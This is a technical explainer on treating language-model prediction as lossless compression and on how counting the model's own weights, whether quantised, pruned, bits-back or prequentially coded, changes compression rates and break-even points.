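# Counting the model's own size when treating prediction as compression

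## How does a predictor become a compressor, and why does its size matter?

Lossless compression means writing data in fewer bits so that a receiver can still recover the original exactly. It is mathematically interchangeable with prediction, which means assigning probabilities to what comes next. Any model that assigns probabilities to the next letter, pixel or sound sample can drive a lossless compressor, and better predictions give shorter files. Large language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, so they are strong text compressors, and some researchers argue that good compression amounts to intelligence or at least measures it. But a large language model can itself take up hundreds of gigabytes, often far more than the text it compresses, so how well it ranks as a compressor depends heavily on whether its size is counted.

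In the basic arrangement, the sender and receiver have the same predictor. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and gave them the right letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each miss. An identical twin who made exactly the same guesses could restore the text by guessing at each dash. Two copies of a prediction device, one at each end of a communication line, could do the same.

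In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. The first guess was right for 79 of 102 symbols. *Meet LLMc* (2025), from SyFI, a research group at the University of Washington, describes a compressor that works in much the same way. A language model ranks the possible next tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), and the compressor stores the rank of the actual next token.

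The sender and receiver must use exactly the same probabilities. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2009) explains that people predict language well but cannot compress it because no two people assign the same probabilities to every sentence, and one person's probabilities drift over time. A computer can repeat a calculation exactly, but if rounding on the receiver's hardware changes a probability, decoding can go wrong from that letter onwards.

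### Arithmetic coding

Ranks discard the predictor's confidence, since a correct first guess counts as "1" whether the predictor gave it a probability of 99% or 30%. Arithmetic coding, which dates from 1976, uses the probabilities. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) give a worked example that encodes the string AIXI using an alphabet of A, I and X.

To encode AIXI, the coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45, I gets 0.45 to 0.75, and X gets the rest. The first letter is A, so the coder keeps only A's interval. After an A, the model gives A a probability of 0.2, I 0.6 and X 0.2, and the coder divides the interval from 0 to 0.45 in those proportions. The second letter is I, so the coder keeps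 the part from 0.09 to 0.36. Repeating this for X and the final I leaves the interval from 0.322 to 0.341.

No other four-letter string leads to that interval, so any number inside it identifies AIXI. The sender writes one such number in binary, where each digit halves the range. The digit 0 stands for everything from 0 to 0.5, 01 for 0.25 to 0.5, and 010 for 0.25 to 0.375. Six digits, 010101, narrow the range to between 0.328125 and 0.34375, which extends past the interval's upper end of 0.341. A seventh digit gives 0101010, whose range of 0.328125 to 0.3359375 is entirely inside the interval. The message takes seven bits, compared with 32 for four letters at one byte each.

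To decode, the receiver reads the seven bits as the number 0.328125 and repeats the divisions. The number falls between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. Within that stretch it falls between 0.09 and 0.36, so the second letter is I, and so on. The receiver needs the model's probabilities at every step and a way to know when to stop, such as the length of the string or an end symbol.

The length of the message follows from the width of the final interval. Each round multiplies the width by the probability of the letter that occurred, so the final width is the probability the model gave to the whole string, here about 0.019. Each binary digit halves the range, so it takes about log₂(1/w) digits to pin down an interval of width w. And since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the cost splits up letter by letter:

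code length ≈ −log₂ p(first letter) − log₂ p(second letter, given the first) − …

In the example, the opening A takes 1.15 bits, the I after it 0.74, and the last two letters 3.83 together, for a total of 5.72. The actual message is longer because it must use a whole number of digits and because its range had to fit entirely inside the interval. This adds less than two bits per message, however long the text. Under Mahoney's looser rule, any number inside the interval will do, so six digits would be enough here. A letter with probability one half takes one bit, a letter with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, and a certain letter takes none. A letter with probability zero has no code, so a usable model must give some probability to everything that might occur.

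The quantity −log₂ p is the log loss. Training a language model adjusts its weights, the learned numbers in the network, to lower the average log loss on the training text. Delétang and colleagues point out that the standard way of training a language model is therefore already an attempt at maximum compression. If the data come from some true distribution, no code can have an average length below the entropy of that distribution. A model with different probabilities gives a longer code on average, and the expected extra length is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

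A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If appending a certain letter makes a compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of 2⁻³, or one in eight. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, in this way to continue half-finished images. The results were incoherent and much noisier than those of Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights.

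### From loss to bits per byte

Researchers usually report log loss in nats per token. A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, and it equals about 1.44 bits. For comparison with file sizes the useful unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = (nats per token) ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analyse a contest for very small language models whose baseline entry had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, averaging about 2.4 bytes each. A loss of 2.04 nats per token is 2.94 bits per token, and dividing by 2.4 gives 1.22 bits per byte, which was the baseline's score. Plain text takes eight bits per byte, so an arithmetic coder running on this model would shrink the text to about 15% of its size. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, averaging 3.7 bytes, the same score would correspond to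 3.14 nats per token. The loss per token would look half as large again, for a file of the same length.

A model's score in bits per byte depends on its tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. Paudel and Sheshappanavar, like many others, call bits per byte independent of the tokeniser, but this is true only of the unit. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tested untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits to encode because there are more to choose from, but there are also fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two released tokenisers, each with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training because one of them allows tokens to run across word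 boundaries. A tokeniser's vocabulary comes from counting frequent strings in real text, so a receiver who has the tokeniser already has some information about the language.

In trained models, a larger vocabulary can improve or worsen compression. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on part of a Wikipedia file, then used them to compress the whole file. A network with 200,000 weights compressed it to 19.3% of its size using a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, and to 22.9% using single characters. A network with 38 million weights did better with single characters, reaching 6.4%, compared with 9.0% using the 20,000 tokens.

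Comparisons of bits per byte across languages partly compare encodings, because characters in different languages take different numbers of bytes. In the common UTF-8 encoding, a character of English text takes about one byte, an Arabic one about two and a Chinese one about three (*Learning to Learn a Language*, 2026).

### The decompressor loophole

These scores count only the length of the message, not the size of the decompressor. Mahoney points out that a decompressor could store a copy of the test file, in which case the compressed file can be empty. The Hutter Prize is a competition to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia, and its question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, gives the same example of a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that prints the text from an archive of zero bytes. This is equivalent to a model that gives the test text a probability of 1 and every other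 text a probability of 0. Its log loss on the test text is zero, the best possible, but it is useless on any other text. The opposite extreme is a model that gives all texts of the same length equal probability, which takes almost no space to describe but does not make the text any shorter.

Milder forms of the trick can occur without bad faith. A compressor may come with a word list, or a network may have seen the test text during training and kept passages of it in its weights. Counting the model's size deals with all of these. As *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* observes, memorised answers then only move from the compressed file into the model, and they count towards the entrant's total size in either place.

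A compression score can therefore be interpreted only if we know what the receiver already has. The figures for a program like LLMc apply only when both parties already have the language model on disk. Someone starting with an empty computer would have to obtain the model first.

| What one could charge for | What the receiver does with it | How large it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Computes the probabilities | Two bytes each in the accounting of Delétang and colleagues, so 140 GB for 70 billion |
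| Architecture | Combines the weights in the right way | A short piece of code |
| Training code | Rebuilds the weights instead of receiving them | A short piece of code |
| Tokeniser | Turns tokens back into bytes | A list of thousands to hundreds of thousands of strings |
| Random seed | Starts training from the same initial weights | A few bytes |
| Training data | Repeats the training | Often terabytes |
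| Computing time | Runs the model, and trains it if necessary | Not a number of bits, so it needs an exchange rate |

The items in the table would not all be counted at once. The weights are the product of the architecture, training code, seed and training data, so a receiver who gets the weights does not need the means of making them. Sending the means instead can take far less space. As the Hutter Prize page explains, an untrained network has a simple description: its structure, its learning algorithm, a few settings and a fixed rule for the starting weights, all in human-written code. If the receiver can train the network on the text itself as it arrives (prequential coding), the model's counted size drops from gigabytes to the size of a modest program. If the training needs outside data, somebody has to decide whether to count those data too.

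### Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it with no other input, so it counts the model, data and decoder together. For any real compressor, the size of the compressed file plus the decompressor gives an upper bound. The exact value cannot be computed in general, and Mahoney gives a short proof. If a program could compute it, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. If that longer program is itself shorter than 10,000 bits, then the string's complexity is also below 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. If it is not, choosing a large enough number in place of 10,000 produces the same contradiction. Short descriptions can also be practically impossible to find. A billion zero bytes encrypted with the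 key "foobar" have a tiny complexity, but they look like noise to anyone without the key.

The definition depends on the programming language, or reference machine, but only up to a constant. A program in one language will run in another with a translator added, and the translator's length does not depend on the string. The constant doesn't matter for theorems about ever longer strings, but it may matter for a particular file, because the constant can be arbitrarily large. A reference machine could have a 140 GB language model built in, or the whole test file, which would reopen the loophole. In practice people avoid this by agreeing on an ordinary programming language that nobody designed around the data.

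The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, applies this idea to choosing between models. The preferred model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, including any bits counted for the model. In the simplest form, the two-part code, the total is the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. Suppose 1,000 tosses of a coin give 510 heads. A code for a fair coin takes 1,000 bits. A code for a coin with a 51% bias takes about 999.7, but the sender must also state the bias, which takes more than the 0.3 bits it saves, so MDL selects the fair coin.

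### The claim about intelligence

The strong claim is that compression and intelligence are fundamentally the same ability, while a weaker one is that compressed size is a good measure of intelligence, whatever intelligence turns out to be. Marcus Hutter, the Google DeepMind researcher behind the prize, argues that better compressors can predict better, that acting well depends on predicting well, and that compression ratios can therefore serve as measures of intelligence. Matt Mahoney, who runs a related benchmark, proposed compressing a standard text as an alternative to Turing's imitation game in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the correspondence between compressors and predictors to explain why models learn useful things from unlabelled data, in a talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised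 Learning*. Jack Rae, then at OpenAI, argued in his talk "Compression for AGI" that models which compress their source data better learn more general capabilities from it. The talk's abstract appears in Fu (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*.

These four researchers use "compression" for three different quantities. Hutter and Mahoney include the decompressor's size in the total, while Rae counts the training program but not the weights. Sutskever's version lets the receiver consult a second dataset without counting its size.

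## What happens when the weights are counted in the compressed file?

When the receiver does not have the model, the simplest solution is to send it ahead of the data, as in the two-part code. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, define its length, for weights θ, as

total length = L(θ) − log₂ p_θ(data)

Here L(θ) is the length of the weights in a code the sender and receiver agreed on in advance, and the second term is the log loss on the data. The sender may choose any θ, and the best choice minimizes the total.

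### How precisely to state a parameter

A parameter is usually a real number, so the sender has to round it. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes, the precision chosen for a neural network's weights shifts the balance between the two terms. If the rounding is too coarse, the model fits the data badly. If it is too fine, the extra digits take up more space than they save.

Suppose 1,000 coin tosses give 700 heads. At one bit per toss, they take 1,000 bits. Under a model with a 70% chance of heads, each head takes 0.515 bits and each tail 1.737, for a total of 881 bits. The sender must also state that probability. If the sender and receiver have agreed on 32 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, naming one takes five bits. The nearest to 0.7 is 0.703, and using it instead of 0.7 adds only 0.03 bits to the encoded tosses. The total is about 886 bits, a saving of 114.

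Storing the bias as a 32-bit number would bring the total to 913 bits, with no visible gain in fit. Choosing from eight values would take only three bits, but the nearest value could be 0.06 away from the best one. For a coin like this, an error of that size adds about 13 bits to the compressed data.

Five bits is half of log₂ 1,000, and the same rule holds for other amounts of data. Around the best value of the parameter, the code length of the data follows a parabola, so small errors cost very little. For a coin with bias p, an error of δ adds about

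n δ² ÷ (2 p (1 − p) ln 2) bits

where n is the number of tosses. On a grid of √n evenly spaced values, the nearest one is at most 1/(2√n) away, and for the coin above an error of that size adds about 0.9 bits. Naming one of the √n values takes log₂ √n bits, which is ½ log₂ n. Each further halving of the grid takes one more bit, when there is less than one bit left to save. In statistical terms, 1,000 tosses only determine the bias to within about 0.015, and any digits beyond that describe chance. Four times as many tosses justify one more bit.

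With k parameters, the rule gives (k/2) log₂ n bits for the model. For a billion observations, that is 15 bits per parameter, close to the 16 that neural networks commonly use, but this is largely a coincidence. The rule assumes far more observations than parameters, and that changing any parameter changes the predictions. In a neural network, many combinations of weights can change with almost no effect on the output. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a version of the rule that covers such models. The extra length grows roughly as λ log₂ n, where the learning coefficient λ replaces k/2 and can be much smaller.

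### Large language models with their weights included

Delétang and colleagues applied this accounting to large language models. They used one gigabyte each of three kinds of data: English Wikipedia (a standard test file called enwik9), small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The language models were Meta's Llama 2 and three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla, all of which were trained mainly or only on text. They also trained some very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file.

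The models can only take in a limited amount at a time, so they compressed the data in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. The conventional compressors gzip and LZMA2 (the method 7-Zip uses) could draw on much more of the file.

The study reports two compression rates for each compressor. The raw rate is the compressed size divided by the original size, and the adjusted rate adds the model's size to the compressed size before dividing. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla 70B is 140 times the size of the test file, so its weights add 14,000 percentage points to the adjusted rate.

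| Compressor | Model size | Wikipedia, raw | Wikipedia, adjusted | Images, raw | Speech, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | negligible | 32.3% | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | negligible | 23.0% | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 6.4 MB | 17.0% | 17.7% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 11.3% | 211.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 14 GB | 10.2% | 1,410.2% | 54.7% | 23.6% |
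| Llama 2 7B | 14 GB | 8.9% | 1,408.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The image and speech figures for Chinchilla 70B come from the results table of the revised paper. Its abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%, both 4.6 points lower. By either set of figures, a model trained on text has a better raw rate than PNG on images (58.5%) and FLAC on sound (30.3%), which were designed for those kinds of data.

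The largest model has the best raw rate on all three datasets but the worst adjusted rate by a wide margin. Using it to send one gigabyte of Wikipedia would mean sending 140 gigabytes, including the weights. The small transformer still beats LZMA2 on Wikipedia with its weights included, so the adjusted rate does not rule out all neural networks. However, the small transformer was trained only on Wikipedia, and it more than doubles the size of images and speech.

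Part of Chinchilla's raw score may also come from memorised passages of the test file, because its training data included Wikipedia.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) looked for model sizes at which a pre-trained transformer could beat standard compressors even with its weights counted. They trained transformers with up to 20 million weights on 165 GB of text, images or sound, and tested them on one gigabyte from other sources. With weights included, their best model compressed Reddit posts to 21.7% of their original size, compared with 28.6% for LZMA2. The figures for speech were 48.7%, compared with 53.8% for FLAC, and for photographs of faces 28.5%, compared with 42.6% for PNG. The abstract also lists the newer image format JPEG XL among the methods the models can outperform, but the paper's results table shows JPEG XL doing better,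 at 26.0%.

### The best size depends on the amount of data

Delétang and colleagues also varied the size of their small transformers and measured the adjusted rate on 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of Wikipedia. On each file, the rate first improved as the model grew and then got worse. The best model was larger for larger files. At 16 bits per weight, an additional weight improves the adjusted rate only if it saves more than 16 bits over the whole file, and it can save more bits over a larger file.

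The same pattern appears in Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *L3TC*, who built small compressors for phones and trained them on the first 100 MB of the Wikipedia file. These are their figures for the four sizes:

| Weights | 100 MB, raw | 100 MB, adjusted | 1 GB, raw | 1 GB, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 17.55% | 17.95% | 18.48% | 18.48% |
| 800,000 | 15.68% | 17.28% | 17.56% | 17.72% |
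| 3.2 million | 13.81% | 20.23% | 16.23% | 16.87% |
| 12 million | 11.24% | 35.24% | 16.00% | 18.40% |

The largest model has the best raw rate on both files. The 800,000-weight model has the best adjusted rate on the smaller file, and the 3.2-million-weight model has the best on the larger. The 12-million-weight model has a big raw advantage on the smaller file, which it trained on, but almost none on the larger one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting.

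The adjusted rates are probably too low, because the stated numbers of weights seem to leave out the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The vocabulary has 16,000 tokens, and the 3.2-million-weight model represents each with 256 numbers, so one table would hold about 4 million weights. Including it would raise that model's rate on the larger file from 16.9% to about 17.7%, or 18.5% if the model has separate tables for input and output. The best model size for the smaller file would drop to 200,000 weights, but the larger model would still have the lower rate on the larger file.

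### How much data would pay for a large model?

The rates in the study by Delétang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much data a model has to compress before it makes up for its own size. If one model is larger than another by some number of gigabytes, and saves a certain fraction of every gigabyte of data, then

break-even point = extra model size ÷ difference in raw rates

For Chinchilla 70B and LZMA2, the extra size is 140 GB and the difference is 23.0% − 8.3% = 14.7%. Dividing 140 by 0.147 gives about 950 GB.

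| Larger model | Compared with | Extra size | Saved per GB of text | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | LZMA2 | 2 GB | 117 MB | 17 GB |
| Chinchilla 70B | LZMA2 | 140 GB | 147 MB | 950 GB |
| Chinchilla 7B | Chinchilla 1B | 12 GB | 11 MB | 1.1 TB |
| Chinchilla 70B | Chinchilla 7B | 126 GB | 19 MB | 6.6 TB |

Among the three Chinchilla models, the smallest is therefore the best choice for up to about 1.1 TB of text, the middle one from there to 6.6 TB, and the largest only beyond that. Going from 7 to 70 billion weights improves the raw rate by less than two percentage points, so it takes a lot of text to offset the size of the extra 63 billion weights. The published rates are rounded to one decimal place, so the true value of the 6.6 TB threshold could be between 6.3 and 7 TB.

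These estimates assume that the rates measured on one gigabyte would hold on thousands. They might not, because English Wikipedia does not contain terabytes of text and the rest would have to come from elsewhere. A stronger competitor would also raise the break-even point. Zhang and colleagues list a rate of 10.66% for nncp, a program that trains its own network while it compresses. If that rate also stayed constant, Chinchilla 70B would need about 5.9 TB to overtake it. For images, the paper's abstract and table give different rates. Chinchilla 70B would overtake LZMA2 at about 1.4 TB using the table, and at a little under 1 TB using the abstract.

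### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Two bytes per weight is a convention, and a better code for the weights would lower all these break-even points. The weights can be compressed without changing them. Many current models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the rough size of the number) and seven for the remaining digits. Most trained weights are of similar size, so they use few exponents. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents in use, and each exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information but takes up eight. The sign and the remaining digits look almost random.

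This leaves about 10.6 bits of information in each 16-bit weight, if the code treats weights one at a time. *ZipServ* (2026) therefore puts the theoretical limit on compression at a factor of 1.51. The exponents measured in *NeuralZip* (2026) carry slightly more information, between 2.7 and 3.3 bits, so those weights can be compressed a little less. At 10.6 bits per weight, Chinchilla 70B would take up 93 GB and would overtake LZMA2 at about 630 GB of data.

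Ordinary compression programs do worse on weights. Delétang and colleagues compressed a transformer with 38 million weights only to 92.2% of its size with gzip and 89.1% with LZMA2. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues got almost the same results. Both groups used another 16-bit format, float16, whose five-bit exponent leaves less to remove.

Larger savings require changing the weights. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values, for example 16 values for a four-bit code. Most methods divide the weights into groups and store a scale, and often an offset, for each group so that these few values are enough. *BayesQ* (2025) gives the full size as the number of weights times the bits per weight, plus the scales, any tables of values, and some headers. A 16-bit scale shared by 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

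Because of such additions, the common "four-bit" formats compared in *EntroPack* (2026) take 4.25 or 4.5 bits per weight. EntroPack's own method gives shorter codes to more frequent values and stores the main weight matrices of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, at 4.03 bits per weight.

At 4.25 bits per weight, Chinchilla 70B would shrink from 140 GB to 37 GB. If its predictions got no worse, it would overtake LZMA2 at about 250 GB of data and would overtake an equally quantised Chinchilla 7B at about 1.8 TB. Both thresholds fall by a factor of 3.8, but for a given amount of data there is still a model size beyond which more weights add more to the compressed file than they save.

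Quantisation reduces the space each weight takes but still stores every weight, including those that the training data hardly affected. A model with twice as many weights takes twice as much space even if it has learned nothing more. The same is true of lossless compression. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) gives the code length as the number of weights times the average information in each, plus a few kilobytes for the code table.

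The number of bits used to store each weight also can't fall much further. Xu cites an estimate that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. If that is right, storing the weights in far fewer bits must discard something the model has learned.

### An existing language model at 18%

*Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling* (Tsai, 2026) shows the effect of quantisation on the adjusted rate most clearly. It reports a rate of about 18% on enwik9 for an existing language model. Tsai quantised four small, publicly available models to different precisions, with no further training. Each cell in the table gives the raw rate, then the adjusted rate.

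| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5% / 255.7% | 8.7% / 70.4% | 9.3% / 55.6% | 21.6% / 52.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 10.4% / 109.2% | 10.6% / 35.3% | 10.9% / 29.4% | 13.8% / 26.2% |
| SmolLM-360M | 10.0% / 82.4% | 10.1% / 28.2% | 10.7% / 24.2% | 17.4% / 26.4% |
| SmolLM-135M | 11.4% / 38.3% | 11.7% / 18.4% | 12.9% / 18.0% | 25.7% / 29.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing a small model. Going from Llama-3.2-1B to SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million weights, lowers the adjusted rate from 255.7% to 38.3% and raises the raw rate by only three points. Quantising the weights to four bits then lowers the adjusted rate to 18.4%. Going from four bits to three lowers the total only slightly, because the model shrinks by about 17 MB but the compressed text grows by about 12 MB. At two bits, the predictions get so much worse that the total rises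 again.

These figures are for the quantisation method HQQ, which fits the rounded weights to the original weights. Another method, GPTQ, fits the outputs of each layer on sample text. Tsai gave GPTQ 128 samples from enwik9 itself, but it still did slightly worse at three bits, with an adjusted rate of 18.6%.

The adjusted rate of 18.0% is slightly too low because it leaves out the scales and offsets stored with the weights. It exceeds the raw rate by 5.1 points, which is the 51 MB that 135 million weights take at exactly three bits each. If the scales and offsets added a quarter to half a bit per weight, as in the common four-bit formats, the rate would be 18.4% to 18.8%.

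Tsai calls the result the state of the art for models used without additional training. Delétang and colleagues had already reached 17.7% with a transformer about one-eighth the size of the quantised SmolLM, trained on the first tenth of the file. SmolLM predicts better because of its general knowledge of English, but for a single gigabyte of Wikipedia, the much smaller specialised model gives a slightly smaller compressed file when the weights are included.

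### Charging only for what the weights have learned

Pruning reduces the number of bits needed to describe the weights by setting the least useful ones to zero, usually with some retraining to restore accuracy. The receiver then needs the values and positions of the remaining weights. If one weight in ten remains, the positions take about 0.47 bits per original weight, and the values, at 16 bits each, take another 1.6. This comes to about 2.1 bits per original weight instead of 16, but for a given proportion of remaining weights, the total length still grows with the size of the network.

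Another approach is to restrict training to a few random directions, say 300 in a space with millions of dimensions. The sender starts from random weights and adjusts them only along those directions. Both sides can generate the starting point and the directions from the same random seed, so the sender transmits only the seed and 300 numbers. The length of this code depends on the number of directions, not the number of weights. However, the best network within such a small subspace may not be very good.

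Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on a task with much less data. The receiver already has the images, so the sender transmits only their labels. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs. Both datasets have ten possible labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits, followed by the network's accuracy on new images.

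| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 (98.4%) | over 428,000 (92.9%) |
| Pruned and quantised weights | over 400 (98.4%) | over 14,000 (93.3%) |
| Random subspace | over 9.3 (90%) | over 93 (70%) |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 (98.2%) | 89.0 (66.5%) |

The entries marked "over" count only the weights, and would be larger if they included the labels. Pruning and quantisation shorten the code by a factor of 20 to 30, but on CIFAR-10 the result is still more than 80 times as long as the plain labels. The random subspace makes the code for the weights short enough, but accuracy is much lower.

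Similar restrictions can allow an adjustment to an existing language model to be encoded in very few bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several kinds of adaptor, which are small sets of additional weights trained on top of a fixed model. A standard adaptor for a model with a billion weights took about 2 million bits even with two-bit quantisation, and more restricted kinds were 1,000 to 10,000 times shorter. These lengths don't include the original model, which the receiver must already have.

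### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

The remaining code in the table lets every weight have its own precision. It goes back to *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993). Hinton and van Camp started from weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights in proportion to their squares. This penalty is the length of a two-part code in which the weights follow a bell curve around zero and all have the same precision. They called the uniform precision "a terrible waste of bits", because a network may work just as well with some of its weights stated very roughly.

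In their scheme, training produces a probability distribution for each weight, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single value. A wide spread means the weight's exact value hardly matters. There is a way to send the whole distribution using few bits. Sender and receiver first agree on a prior distribution P for each weight. After training, the sender has a new distribution Q.

The sender uses a string of random bits to draw an exact value w from Q, then sends w to precision t with a code based on P. This takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, which is a lot because t is tiny. The sender then transmits the data, encoded with the drawn weights.

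The receiver decodes the weights and then the data, and can then run the same training on the data to get the same distribution Q. From Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used to pick w. There are −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) of them. If the sender took these bits from another file that also needed sending, the receiver now has that part of the file without a separate transmission, so its length is subtracted from the number of bits used to send w. The precision t cancels, and the net length for the weight is log₂ Q(w) − log₂ P(w). On average, this is the KL divergence from Q to P.

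For the whole network, with α as the prior over all weights and β as the distribution after training, the expected length of this variational code is

KL(β ‖ α) + average over β of [−log₂ p_θ(data)]

The formula keeps the two parts of the two-part code, but the number of bits for a weight now depends on how much training narrowed it down. Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If training moves the weight to 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01, encoding it takes about 6.1 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it takes about 1.5 bits. A weight that stays at its prior adds no bits, so useless weights need not make the code longer.

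When Blier and Ollivier gave the MNIST images random labels, there was nothing to learn, and the encoded length of the weights fell to zero. With the real labels, the weights made up about half of the total length.

Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to a 1990 paper by Wallace and show that the best β is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that follows from combining the prior with the data. This choice gives the shortest code that the prior and the model allow. Any other β makes the code longer by the KL divergence between β and the posterior.

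For the coin with 700 heads, and a prior that treats every bias as equally likely, this ideal length is 886.1 bits. The simple two-part code with 32 values took 886.3 bits, so there is almost nothing to gain with one parameter. The gain could be larger for networks with millions of weights that the data only loosely determine.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for such networks. The usual approximation gives each weight an independent bell curve, which ignores the many ways a change to one weight can make up for a change to another. Blier and Ollivier's variational codes were shorter than the plain labels on both datasets, by a factor of nine on MNIST but by less than half on CIFAR-10. The networks with the shortest codes were small and not very accurate on CIFAR-10.

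The scheme also requires the receiver to repeat the training to recover the random bits. A receiver who can do that could instead train the network while decoding, and the sender would not have to send any weights. Blier and Ollivier found that this gives much shorter codes.

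## How can a code avoid sending the weights?

The receiver can compute the weights instead of receiving them. Both sides start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's initial predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their copies of the network on it. The two copies are still identical and now predict a little better, so the next piece of data takes fewer bits. At the end, the receiver has the data and can also build the trained network.

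This is a prequential code. The statistician Philip Dawid coined the word from "predictive" and "sequential". In 1984 he proposed judging statistical methods by how well they predict each observation from the earlier ones, and Rissanen developed the same idea as a code within MDL at about the same time. Ordinary compressors such as gzip do something similar. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier text, which the receiver has already decoded, so the sender doesn't need to supply a dictionary.

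### The procedure

Blier and Ollivier used this version for neural networks:

1. The sender and receiver agree on the architecture, the starting weights, the training method and its settings, and a random seed.
2. The sender encodes the first few items without a model, giving every possible value the same probability, and the receiver decodes them.
3. Both sides train the network on all the data sent so far. They do the same calculation on the same data, so they get the same weights.
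4. The sender encodes the next block of data with those weights, and the receiver decodes it.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the data run out.

The seed matters because training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and both sides must make the same ones. If θ₁ stands for the weights after training on the first block, θ₂ for those after the first two, and so on, then

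code length = (first block without a model) − log₂ p_θ₁(block 2) − log₂ p_θ₂(block 3) − …

Each term is an ordinary log loss, but always on data that the network has not yet trained on.

A graph of the training loss shows how many items the network has seen on the horizontal axis and how many bits the next one takes on the vertical axis. The prequential code length is the area under the curve. If two networks end at the same loss, the one that got there sooner has the shorter code. In a two-part code, the data take up a rectangle with the height of the final loss, and the weights take additional bits. A prequential code replaces those additional bits with the area between the curve and the rectangle. This area, called the regret, can be used to estimate how much information the model contains.

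Ideally, both sides would retrain after every item, but that would take far too long with a neural network, so Blier and Ollivier retrained each time the amount of data had doubled. For the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, this meant training after 10, 20, 40 images and so on up to 40,960, or 13 times in all. As a result, the network is often out of date. For example, a network trained on only 20,480 images has to predict the labels of the next 20,480. More frequent retraining would probably have given shorter codes than the published ones.

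### The coin again

For simple models, the prequential code and the two-part code are almost equally long. The 1,000 coin tosses with 700 heads show why. A simple way to predict each toss from the earlier ones is Laplace's rule:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

Heads and tails each have a probability of one half on the first toss, so it takes one bit. If it is heads, the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the second toss, so another head would take 0.58 bits and a tail 1.58. After a few hundred tosses, the probability of heads stays close to 0.7.

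The length for each toss depends on the order of heads and tails, but the total does not, because the probabilities always multiply to

(700! × 300!) ÷ 1,001!

This comes to 886.1 bits, within one bit of the two-part code's length. It equals the ideal Bayesian length for the same coin, because a prior that treats every bias as equally likely makes the same prediction as Laplace's rule after each toss.

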